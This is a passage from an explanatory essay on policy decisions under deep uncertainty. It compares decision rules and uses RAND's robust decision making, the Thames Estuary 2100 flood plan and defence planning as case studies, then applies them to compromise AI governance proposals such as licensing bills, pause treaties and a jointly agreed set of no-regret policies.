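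Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can be too cautious. If the probability range is 10% to 70%, the rule selects strict limits, because their loss is 30 and the adaptive policy's expected loss at 70% is 30.4. But at 10%, the adaptive policy's expected loss is only 11.2. Choosing strict limits therefore reduces the expected loss by at most 0.4 and can increase it by up to 18.8, and the adaptive policy is better for almost every probability in the range.

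### Good enough across many futures

Many planners who face deep uncertainty now look for a policy that gives acceptable results in a wide range of plausible futures, rather than the best policy. Philosophers call this robust satisficing, and it is the usual decision rule in a planning procedure called robust decision making. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) similarly recommends that governments, which can't afford to prepare for every kind of AI emergency, favour abilities that would be useful in many futures and cheap protection against the most severe ones.

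To apply the idea to the four policies, a government has to decide how large an expected loss it can accept. The table shows the probabilities of the dangerous future at which each policy stays within that limit.

| Largest acceptable expected loss | Light rules | Half measures | Strict limits | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Up to 5% | Never | Never | Never |
| 20 | Up to 20% | Up to 17% | Never | Up to 37.5% |
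| 30 | Up to 30% | Up to 33% | Always | Up to 69% |

Light rules have the widest acceptable range if the limit is 5, the adaptive policy does if it is 20, and strict limits do if it is 30. People who disagree about AI policy could therefore continue their argument by disputing what counts as acceptable.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, raise two challenges to robust satisficing, one of which is that it may depend on hidden probabilities. Calling 0% to 37.5% a wider range than 0% to 20% gives every percentage point the same weight, even though the comparison seems to need no forecast. Someone who considered every risk estimate from 0% to 100% equally likely to be correct would have to put the overall chance of the dangerous future at 50%, which is a definite forecast and far more pessimistic than the pessimists' own.

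Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply, which is that if the evidence is too vague to support any single probability, no number in the range is the correct one, so weighting the numbers isn't the same as saying how likely each is to be correct. They aren't sure this will persuade people, especially since planners often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct one exists. The reply fails if planners count futures rather than probabilities, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

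Another objection is that no one should settle for a "good enough" option when a better one is available. The economist Herbert Simon had a good answer for people who have to search for their options. Someone selling a house may sensibly accept a decent offer, because waiting for a better one takes time and might fail. But a government comparing four policies can already see all of them. If it accepted any loss up to 70, half measures would be good enough in both futures, even though the adaptive policy is better in both. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating "good enough" as a minimum requirement and rejecting dominated policies separately.

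They also find a better argument for it in voting theory, which treats each probability in the range as a voter. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed choosing the policy that is best for the largest share of probabilities, as in an election where each voter names one candidate. The adaptive policy would win with about 57% of the votes, against 31% for strict limits and 12% for light rules. But if officials drafted three slightly different versions of the adaptive policy, each best over a third of its range, each would get 19% and strict limits would win. If voters can instead approve every policy they find acceptable, similar versions don't take votes from each other.

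This works only if the standard for approval is fixed. Planners often define an acceptable result as one with low regret, so adding a new policy can change which of the old ones pass. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer an absolute standard, particularly for catastrophes. If the Earth became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, no choice would involve any regret, but the result would still be a catastrophe.

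They concede that other voting methods might be even better and need no standard for "good enough". There is also little practical evidence to settle the matter, because the method is fairly new and governments use it for decisions whose results take decades to appear.

### What a middle policy has to achieve

On expected loss, a policy between two extremes is worth choosing only if its share of the protection is larger than its share of the added loss. Moving from light rules to strict limits adds 30 to the loss in the benign future and prevents a loss of 70 in the dangerous one. Half measures add a third as much loss and prevent 30 of the 70, or 43%. Because the second share is only slightly larger, they are best for a narrow range of probabilities. If they prevented only 20, they would never be the best choice. The adaptive policy adds 27% as much loss as strict limits and provides 86%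 of the protection. Hurwicz's rule gives the same answer for these policies.

Savage's rule favors intermediate policies more than Wald's rule does. Suppose the government can choose light rules, strict limits or a policy with seven-tenths of the cost and protection of strict limits. The intermediate policy would lose 21 in the benign future and 51 in the dangerous one. Its largest regret would be 21, lower than the 30 for strict limits, so Savage's rule would select it. Wald's rule would reject it because its largest loss would be 51, compared with 30 for strict limits.

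In the drug example, each patient could benefit regardless of what the others received, so treating two-thirds of them gave two-thirds of the benefit. Partial limits on AI might not reduce the risk proportionally. Suppose the seven-tenths policy is a treaty that binds seven of the ten leading laboratories, and any of the other three could cause the disaster alone. The treaty would still bring a loss of 21, and in the dangerous future the disaster would add the full loss of 100. The largest regret would be 91, compared with 70 for light rules.

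## How climate and defence planners act without an agreed forecast

The adaptive policy did well in most of the earlier comparisons, but the loss figures were invented. Water companies, flood engineers and armed forces have had to draw up real adaptive plans, often for people who disagree about the future.

### Running the analysis backwards

People usually plan by agreeing on the most likely future and then finding the best plan for it. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this "predict-then-act". It works well when predictions are accurate and nobody disputes them. Otherwise, people may argue about the forecast and never get to the plan, or trust the forecast and build something that fails when the future turns out differently. Splitting the difference can end the argument, but the plan still depends on a single forecast.

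Robust Decision Making (RDM), a method from RAND, starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which it fails. Lempert and colleagues give the example of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. In 2005 the agency wrote a 25-year plan that relied on using much more groundwater and recycled water, but it didn't consider climate change. From 2007, RAND researchers helped it to reconsider:

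1. **Frame the choice.** The agency and local people discussed their goals, their options and what they didn't know, such as future rainfall and the price of imported water. The agency counted the plan as failing in any future where its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate.
2. **Run the plan through many futures.** A computer model calculated the plan's cost up to 2030 in 200 futures, each with different assumptions. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them.
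3. **Find the conditions in which it fails.** Costs were high only when three things happened together. Rainfall fell by at least 10%, at least 3% less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.
4. **Revise the plan.** The researchers kept the plan's early steps but added a check every five years. If the projected gap between supply and demand had grown beyond a set size, the agency would act. This cut the failures to about 30.
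5. **Compare the trade-offs.** Making every proposed improvement at once would have prevented almost all the failures, but it would also have been the hardest course to carry out. The agency chose the adaptive plan with some extra early work on recycling and on storing water from wet years. That version failed in 25 futures.

The five-yearly check accounts for about 90 of the 95 failures the agency avoided in the model, and it didn't change the work needed at the start. Lempert and colleagues say the process won support even from people who were dubious about climate change. Those people didn't have to accept a forecast of drought, because the plan committed the agency to act only if the gap grew.

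Analysts use a statistical search to find the conditions under which a plan fails. Suppose a plan fails in 200 of 1,000 runs. Rainfall drops by a tenth in 250 runs, and the plan fails in 160 of those. Low rainfall therefore covers 80% of the failures, and 64% of the runs with low rainfall are failures. If the analysts add a second condition, that imported water also becomes expensive, 150 runs might remain, including 135 failures. Now 90% of the runs that fit the description are failures, but they cover only about 68% of all failures. Analysts look for a short description that does fairly well on both measures, because a water manager can monitor only a few conditions.

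RDM can also help people agree on a decision when they can't agree on a forecast. After the September 11 attacks, American insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and in 2002 Congress promised to help them with very large losses. When the guarantee came up for renewal in 2007, members wanted to know whether it cost taxpayers money. That depended partly on how much future Congresses would pay uninsured owners after an attack. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury assumed no such payments and concluded that the guarantee was a net cost.

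RAND researchers instead tried every level of compensation from 0% to 100%, varied 16 other quantities and ran thousands of combinations. The results depended most on the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses and on how much compensation Congress would pay. According to Lempert and colleagues, the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any level of compensation above zero. Congress renewed the guarantee. Its members still had to judge what their successors would do, but it was much easier to agree that a future Congress would probably pay something than to agree on how much.

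In such cases, it helps to ask what someone would have to believe to prefer one option to another. In the earlier example, half measures beat both light rules and strict limits only if the probability of the risk falls within a narrow range, so people who doubt that it does can reject half measures without agreeing on what the probability is.

### A lake with an unknown threshold

A water shortage builds up over years, and an agency can usually recover from it. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, studied a harder problem, in which the damage may be sudden and permanent. In their example, a community benefits from activities that pollute a lake. Above some unknown level of pollution, the lake becomes eutrophic, meaning algae take over and use up the oxygen that fish need.

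An example with invented numbers shows why waiting for signs of trouble can fail. Suppose half of the phosphorus in a lake washes out each year and a town adds 10 tonnes a year. The lake holds 10 tonnes after the first year, 15 after the second, 17.5 after the third and 18.75 after the fourth, and it would eventually settle at 20. If the lake becomes unhealthy above 18 tonnes, an inspector in the third year finds a healthy lake, although it will cross that threshold the following year unless the town cuts back.

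Whether the lake can recover depends on its sediment. Suppose the sediment releases another 15 tonnes a year once the lake has passed the threshold. Even if the town stops polluting completely, the lake will settle at 30 tonnes and never recover. If the sediment releases only 5 tonnes, the lake will soon fall back below the threshold.

Lempert and Collins ran a computer model of this kind of lake to compare several ways of deciding. One was to choose the strategy with the highest expected value, and another was to follow the precautionary principle. They also tried three definitions of a robust strategy:

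- It gives up some performance under the best estimate so that its results depend less on the assumptions.
- It gives acceptable results across a wide range of futures, which is the robust satisficing discussed earlier.
- It keeps options open.

All three definitions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins concluded that a robust strategy may be preferable to the optimal one when uncertainty is deep enough and there are enough different policies to choose from. They also thought that the robust approaches kept the spirit of the precautionary principle while avoiding some of its faults.

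Another invented example shows that both conditions matter. A town earns $1 million for each tonne it discharges into a lake, but would lose $20 million a year if the lake were ruined. The lake is either fragile and can take 4 tonnes a year but not 12, or sturdy and can take 12. A cautious plan would discharge 4 tonnes a year for ten years while scientists survey the lake to find out which it is, and then the largest safe amount for thirty more. The table gives the average yearly profit after subtracting $0.5 million a year for the survey.

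| Plan | 5% chance the lake is fragile | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Always 4 tonnes | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Always 12 tonnes | $11.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Start with 4 tonnes and survey | $9.2 million | $6.5 million |

A town that is confident the chance of a fragile lake is 5% should discharge 12 tonnes. If it can't tell whether the chance is 5% or 50%, choosing the survey plan instead would lower its expected profit by $1.8 million a year at 5% and raise it by $4.5 million at 50%. The survey plan has the higher expected profit whenever the chance is above about 18%.

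Without the survey, caution is much less attractive. The town would give up $7 million a year if the chance was 5% and gain only $2 million if it was 50%. The survey is worthless if the town can find the threshold only by crossing it.

### The Thames

London has followed an adaptive flood plan called Thames Estuary 2100 since 2012. The Environment Agency, England's flood authority, runs it with local partners. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river in the east of the city, protects London from storm tides, and engineers designed it in the 1970s to last until 2030. The plan covers what comes next and, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*, benefits 1.42 million people.

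Met Office modelling for the Environment Agency in 2012 suggested that climate change could raise the local sea level by 20 to 90 centimetres this century, according to the climate news site Carbon Brief. The planners also wanted to know what they would do in a much worse case. They first considered extreme water levels 4.2 metres higher than today's, then reduced this to 2.7 metres after further research.

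The Thames planners put together alternative series of measures, known as pathways, for different amounts of sea-level rise, rather than building for 55 centimetres, the midpoint between 20 and 90. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* explains that there were originally four pathways. They ranged from improving the existing defences to closing the estuary with a permanent barrage. Several begin with the same work, so London can start on one and change to another if the sea rises faster.

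There are now seven options for the barrier itself. The agency could upgrade the present one, with or without marshes set aside to hold flood water, or convert it by adding a second set of gates and locks. It could also build a new barrier at either of two sites downstream, with one set of gates or two. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* gives the main deadlines:

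| Deadline | Work |
|---|---|
| 2040 | Choose an option for the barrier, and raise some downstream walls by 30 to 60 cm |
| 2050 | Raise some upstream walls by about 50 cm |
| 2070 | Have the chosen option working, and raise downstream walls by a further 100 to 150 cm |
| 2090 | Raise some upstream walls by another 50 cm |
| 2120 | Have a barrier with a second set of gates and locks |

If projections of sea-level rise change, the deadlines for London's flood walls may change too, but their heights will not. A forecast error therefore mostly affects when London builds, which the agency can correct along the way, and doesn't leave the city with walls of the wrong height for the rest of the century.

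To correct the timing, the agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences and the number of people and properties in the floodplain. It reviews them every five years and updates the plan every ten.

Because a barrier takes so long to build, the decision has to come well before the sea reaches the dangerous level. If a new barrier is needed once the sea has risen by L, and it takes T years to plan and build while the sea rises by r a year, the latest safe moment to decide is when the rise reaches

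L − rT

Suppose L is 60 centimetres and T is 30 years. If the sea rises by 6 millimetres a year, the agency can wait to decide until the sea has risen by 42 centimetres. At 12 millimetres a year, it has to decide at 24 centimetres. At 25 millimetres a year, the result is −15 centimetres, so waiting for any rise would be too late. An accelerating rise would leave less time.

The plan uses a central forecast only for its timetable. The plan's rates are similar to the "likely" range of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). The extreme cases help the agency decide which options it has to keep open. Using a central forecast this way is sensible because the agency expects to revise it.

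Keeping options open has a cost too, because the agency needs rights to land for every option until it chooses one, and demand for land in the estuary is very high. It doesn't pay for every possibility, though. It thinks current projections don't justify the expense of a second set of gates, although it expects to need them by 2120.

At the plan's first full review, the sea had risen at about the expected rate, so the Environment Agency kept 2070 as the date for replacing or upgrading the barrier. But according to its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, it brought forward the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the decision about the barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The 2012 plan had favoured two of the options, but their advantage had shrunk, so the agency kept all the options open.

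Wear on the barrier may be a more urgent problem than sea-level rise. The agency closed it four times in the 1980s, 35 times in the 1990s and more than 100 times between 2000 and early 2014. PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* reports that it closed 50 times in the winter of 2013/14, the most that the agency's guidance allows in a year. High river flows, not tides, caused most of those closures. Frequent closures leave less time for maintenance, so the agency plans to stop using the barrier for smaller river floods and rely on other protection in parts of west London.

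In August 2026 officials told the Financial Times that London would need to replace the Thames Barrier between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the IET, an engineers' institution. The local news site Greenwich Wire (2026) reported that this was because the gates were closing more often than anticipated. The published plan allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation, so the agency would have to choose between 2020 and 2030, rather than by 2040. Monitoring has apparently given decades of warning, but this may not be enough unless the agency can build faster than it planned.

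### Planning for wars nobody can predict

In the 1990s, the Pentagon judged the size of American forces mainly by whether they could fight two regional wars at nearly the same time, with Iraq and North Korea as the standard examples. Forces that pass this test may still do badly in a war somewhere else, or in the same place with a week's warning instead of a month's.

Capabilities-based planning starts with what forces must be able to do, such as clearing mines from a strait or stopping an armoured advance. Planners then test each ability under many conditions, varying the warning time, the enemy's tactics and which allies help. Paul Davis, a RAND analyst, did much to develop the approach, and the Pentagon adopted it in its 2001 defence review. *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (Davis, 2012) reviews RAND's experience for the Office of the Secretary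 of Defense.

The method needs a fixed budget because almost any military capability would be useful in some war, so a planner who considers enough wars can justify buying everything. With a fixed budget, planners have to say which capabilities they would give up.

James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed a simpler method, assumption-based planning, mainly for the US Army. It doesn't need a computer model or any probabilities:

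1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime and would ruin it if they did.
3. Choose signposts, events that would show that an assumption is failing.
4. Find shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Find hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

Suppose an army's plan relies on a base in another country. A signpost might be the election of a party that wants the base closed. The army could shape events by negotiating a long lease, and hedge by buying ships that can do some of the base's work. But the method can only deal with assumptions that somebody thinks to list. The Californian water agency's 2005 plan relied on a stable climate because nobody had considered the alternative.

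Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes robust decision making (RDM) as partly a combination of assumption-based planning and computer models. RAND tried this combination on choosing which bombs and missiles to buy for aircraft. Loeb (2005) had found that the Pentagon predicted its needs for precision-guided weapons from a few specific war scenarios. Planners couldn't easily see how cost and effectiveness would trade off in other wars.

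In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) combined a fast model that assigns weapons to targets with a program that generated many thousands of futures, varying the threats the United States would face and the money it would have. They looked for the futures in which each buying strategy missed its goals, and found one strategy that did well across a wide range of futures. But they presented the study as a proof of concept, so it is better evidence that analysts can use robust decision making (RDM) for this kind of problem than that RDM has led any air force to buy better weapons.

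An invented example shows what an adaptive strategy could add. An air force has $1 billion to spend on missiles and bombs. Missiles cost $1 million each and can hit any target, while bombs cost $100,000 each and can hit only undefended targets. The air force might face a strong enemy with 800 defended targets and 1,000 undefended ones, or a weak enemy with 100 defended targets and 6,000 undefended ones. The table shows how many targets the air force could hit.

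| Purchase | Strong enemy (1,800 targets) | Weak enemy (6,100 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| 800 missiles and 2,000 bombs | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| 400 missiles and 6,000 bombs | 1,400 | 6,100 |
| Halfway: 600 missiles and 4,000 bombs | 1,600 | 4,600 |
| 400 missiles and 2,000 bombs now, with $400 million kept for later | 1,800 | 6,100 |
| The same, but only half the later order arrives in time | 1,600 | 4,400 |

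The halfway purchase avoids the worst result against either enemy. But the air force can do better by buying what it would need in both wars and waiting to spend the rest. If the warning is long enough for the factories to deliver everything, the air force can hit every target in either war. If only half the order arrives in time, this plan is no better than the halfway purchase against the strong enemy and slightly worse against the weak one.

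### What still has to be decided

These methods don't need an agreed forecast, but someone still has to choose which futures to test. The Thames planners' worst case fell from 4.2 metres to 2.7, and an option that fails at 4 metres looks much better if nobody tests it above 2.7. Planners miss weaknesses if they test too narrow a range, but they may find that no affordable plan passes if the range is very wide.

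How often a plan fails also depends on which futures are tested. The Californian plan failed in about 60% of them, but that isn't its chance of failing, because including more wet futures would have lowered the percentage without changing the plan or the climate. Anyone who picks a plan by counting failures is treating the sampled futures as about equally likely, which is close to the problem of hidden probabilities that Mogensen and Thorstad raised. The conditions in which a plan fails are more informative than the number of failures, because they depend less on which futures are tested.

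The standard of success is also a choice, and a cost limit of 10% or 40% instead of 20% might have led the water agency to a different plan. Participants who disagree about the forecast may find the limit easier to discuss, because it depends on what they can afford. But people who would bear different costs may want different limits.

Running a model thousands of times doesn't correct a mistake in it. If the water researchers had varied prices and population but left out climate change, as the agency did in 2005, none of the runs would have shown the plan's main weakness. Several models can also share a mistake if their makers relied on the same data.

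Adaptation also requires warning signs that appear early enough and first steps that don't rule out later ones. The Thames plan meets both conditions unusually well, because tide gauges measure the sea directly and engineers can raise walls in stages. Adaptation suits the lake less well, because the lake can look healthy a year before it deteriorates.

AI could be more like the lake. A government can use smaller disasters as signposts if they come first, as some members of the expert panel expected. If none do, a plan that waits for one will start too late, even if its later steps are well prepared.

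### Whether the plans have led to better decisions

The evidence that these methods change decisions is fairly good. The Californian agency adopted a different plan, and the Environment Agency moved its deadlines after the first full review of the Thames plan. Lempert and colleagues say that their analysis of terrorism insurance contributed significantly to the debate in Congress, though Congress might have renewed the guarantee anyway.

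It is much harder to show that the new decisions were better. The fall from 120 failures to 25 in California was simulated, and RAND, which reported it, also developed the method. Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, who also worked for RAND, recommended similar methods to the US Air Force in *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (2019). A British official review, *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management*, calls adaptive pathways "the most effective tool available" for long-term planning under uncertainty. The benefits it lists include better collaboration, a better understanding of uncertainty and more support for the plan, which are useful but don't show that floods or costs fell.

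Actual results are also hard to interpret. A robust plan usually costs more than the best plan for the future that occurs, much as home insurance looks like a waste in a year without a fire. One good or bad outcome is therefore weak evidence about the method. A fair test would compare many agencies that used these methods with similar ones that didn't, but even on the Thames, the agency hasn't yet decided which barrier to build, its most expensive choice.

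## Compromise AI policies tested against both forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call compromise on AI policy a natural inclination but "unlikely to work", because some measures reduce the danger in one future and increase it in another.

The main example is open models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can run or alter the model. If AI remains an ordinary tool, this helps because more companies can compete, more researchers can look for flaws, and defenders get the same tools as attackers. But if AI could become a superintelligence that nobody can control, publishing the weights would spread that danger to everyone who downloads them.

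Limits on who may hold powerful AI, such as export controls on chips, licences to build powerful models and bans on publishing weights, have the opposite effects. They could help contain a superintelligence, because governments would have only a few companies to watch. But they would also concentrate power in those companies, and a flaw in one model could affect every product that relied on it. Similarly, computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. A government that left half of the most powerful models open and restricted the rest could have the problems of both approaches.

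Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for research funding, where they think compromise is healthy. A research budget is easy to split, because $50 million for studying rogue AI and $50 million for studying how criminals use chatbots can each produce useful findings. They also list "no regret" measures, which should help however AI develops. These include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring developers to report accidents, protecting whistleblowers and building early-warning systems. Both camps have reasons to want these measures in full, so neither has to compromise on them.

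The advice on open models is less convincing. It is to cautiously promote open release for now and prepare to change course if AI develops differently. But a government can change course only for future models, because it can't recall one that thousands of people have already copied.

### Five policies in two futures

The table tests five policies in the same way. Here, the pessimists are right if AI poses a serious danger of catastrophe; otherwise the optimists are right. "Half strength" means roughly half the staff, coverage or duration.

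| Policy | If the pessimists are right | If the optimists are right | At half strength | Can a government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer transparency | Outsiders see danger sooner but can't stop it | Some paperwork, and better evidence about ordinary harms | Still useful, unless companies hide the worst news | Yes |
| Public evaluation capacity | Officials can test models and recognise a crisis | Some wasted salaries, but useful expertise | Officials test fewer models | Yes, but rebuilding a team takes years |
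| Open model release | A dangerous model can spread beyond anyone's control | More competition, research and defence | A delayed release gives defenders time | Not for models already released |
| Licensing with power to block | The regulator can keep a dangerous model off the market | Useful products arrive late, and large companies gain an advantage | Approval becomes a queue or a formality | Yes, though companies that hold licences may resist |
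| International halt | It prevents catastrophe if nobody cheats | Great benefits arrive late, and states gain power | Development continues wherever the halt doesn't apply | Partly, since nobody can recover the lost years |

Transparency has wide support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks, even after many governments had become less keen on stricter rules. Some reporting duties already apply. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a California law took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's duty to report serious AI incidents followed in August.

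These laws depend on somebody in government being able to work out what caused an incident and contain it. This is the best argument for public evaluation capacity, because reports are of little use to an agency that can't understand them. The government's evaluators could also help public hospitals choose AI products if the danger turned out to be small. Both policies usually keep a fair share of their value at half strength, since testing five models is better than testing none.

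The case for open release is strongest when the danger comes from people misusing AI, because then the defenders need good models too. In that case, a compromise can work if developers publish each model a year after its first release. Software companies can use the model during that year to find and repair weaknesses in their code before criminals get an unrestricted copy. But if the model would be dangerous whenever it was published, waiting a year only postpones the disaster.

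### The power to block a model

Transparency can reveal that a model is dangerous, but someone still needs the power to keep it off the market. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in the US Congress that would give the government this power. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and require evaluations of advanced models.

| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference from the others |
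|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | It sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Officials could limit how fast AI capabilities grow |

None of the three had become law by early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, was the only one with a Republican backer. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Congress had no timetable for voting on three earlier bills, including Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

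Narayanan and Kapoor object to licensing partly because criminals can ignore it and large companies can afford it more easily than small ones. They also argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Governments already license drugs and aircraft, but the danger of AI is disputed, while hardly anyone disputes that bad drugs and aircraft kill people.

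A weak licensing system can have the disadvantages of both licensing and no licensing. Commenting on a proposal for such a system, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that a release requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to enforce it. Suppose developers submit 20 models a year and the agency has enough staff to examine ten. It can approve the other ten without examining them properly, which gives little protection if the pessimists are right, or make them wait, which delays useful products if the optimists are right. The institute suggests that with only about five leading laboratories, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

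A licence can also come too late if, like the MONITOR Act's approval, it applies only to release. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the danger grows inside the companies before anything reaches the public. The SAFE AI Act would address this fear, the pessimists' main one, much better because evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release.

### Stopping, or slowing down

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, wants to go further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out MIRI's draft treaty. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and don't think anyone knows how to make a superintelligence safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main rules:

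- Nobody may train a new model using more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, used about four times as many.
- Training that uses between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs approval and monitoring. Smaller training runs need neither.
- Owners must keep any group of more than 16 advanced chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.
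- Researchers may not work on making general AI more capable, but they may continue to develop specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

The ban on research is the most controversial rule. Scher and colleagues say such bans are normally a bad idea, but they think this one is necessary because better methods cut the number of operations needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, in three years, work that takes 16 chips today would take less than one, and inspectors would have to watch home computers. A treaty that limited chips but not research might therefore fail within a few years.

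A pause would also be weaker if only some countries joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If America and China paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

They admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, burden industry, end America's technological lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. It might last for decades. Governments could lift it after safety researchers had years of successes and experts reached a consensus that the researchers' methods worked. That consensus might never come, given how little the two camps moved towards each other in the 2023 study.

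The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends slowing AI development instead of stopping it. In this scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but America and China agree to delay it until 2040. Several companies in several countries keep working on it, and each government can check that the other is keeping to the deal. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work.

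A ten-year delay is a compromise between an all-out race and a halt that lasts for decades. It slows everyone down, unlike a treaty that only half the world signs, which lets the countries outside it continue at full speed. The delay helps if researchers use the extra years to make AI safer.

If the accelerationists are right, even this plan postpones enormous benefits, though Rodriguez and Cox report that it still involves "economic growth roughly doubling every year". If the people who expect slow change are right, the delay would do little harm, but companies and governments would still have to put up with the inspections.

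A country may refuse to sign an agreement even if compliance can be checked. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, terms Washington is likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that kept America well ahead as containment. The two governments might therefore reject any compromise between these deals, even if both feared losing control of AI.

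### Overlap is different from the midpoint

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people behind *AI 2027*. It grew partly out of a two-day workshop, where some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the five agree on several points about policy:

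- Researchers haven't solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, so nobody should rely on a solution as the only defence.
- AI systems shouldn't control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers need stronger protection.
- Governments should build the expertise to track and evaluate AI.
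- It is generally good for AI to spread through the economy.
- Rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

These policies are in the overlap between the two sides, since each would choose them based on its own forecast. A midpoint between the policies each side prefers may be one that neither would choose. Similarly, if one friend is allergic to nuts and another to milk, they can share a tomato pasta, but a dish with half the usual nuts and cheese would make both ill.

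The agreement on policies is also more durable than a shared forecast, because none of the shared policies depended on one. All five expected that AI as capable as the best humans at virtually everything would probably not arrive before 2029, but that agreement lasted about a year. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* slightly shortened the group's forecasts, and by November the group thought that a runaway acceleration of AI research would probably happen in 2027.

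However, the overlap may be too weak to prevent a catastrophe. The statement calls for governments to watch for a secret burst of AI progress but doesn't specify what they should do if they find one. The five still disagree about what would work then. Narayanan and Kapoor favour controls that don't depend on an AI's goals, but Asterisk reports that the *AI 2027* group expects these to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Not all pessimists and optimists signed the statement, either. MIRI thinks only a halt is acceptable, and many accelerationists would oppose compulsory audits.

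The shared policies are therefore better as a first stage than as a final settlement. They would help people find out which forecast is closer to the truth, and a later stage would need stronger powers if it turned out to be the pessimistic one.

### Matching policies to dates

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly sorts policies by how much they depend on when very powerful AI arrives. Technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate models and forums for international talks are worth having whether that AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it is coming soon, and waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if it isn't.

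Governments should plan each AI policy separately instead of planning everything around a middle date. Security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because preparing too late would do more harm than preparing too early. Support for research should continue whatever the forecast. Governments can help workers as job losses occur, but they have to set up the benefits and retraining programmes in advance. A government can therefore sensibly prepare for dangerous AI in 2028 and for mass unemployment in 2040, without believing that either date is the most likely.

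The researchers also suggest two signs that should make people reconsider the longer timelines: AI that can complete weeks-long software projects on its own, and AI that does more than half of AI research.

METR's November 2026 report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* suggests that the first sign is close. METR estimates AI models' "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours and was doubling about every 3.6 months. On that trend, models would be able to complete a two-week project, or about 80 working hours, at the same success rate in less than six months.

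People could still argue about whether that counts. A model that succeeds half the time isn't reliable, and METR's 27-hour figure is for tasks with checkable answers, which many real projects don't have. But METR tested public models, and the laboratories may already have better ones.

The second sign is harder to see from outside. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the other half at their old pace, research would go twice as fast, so the estimate roughly fits the 50% mark. This inference is loose, because progress also depends on chips and METR wasn't measuring the share of research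 done by AI.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions prevent the public from checking one of the two signs. A government that plans to act on this sign first needs the right to see the evidence.

### Whether there is still time to adapt

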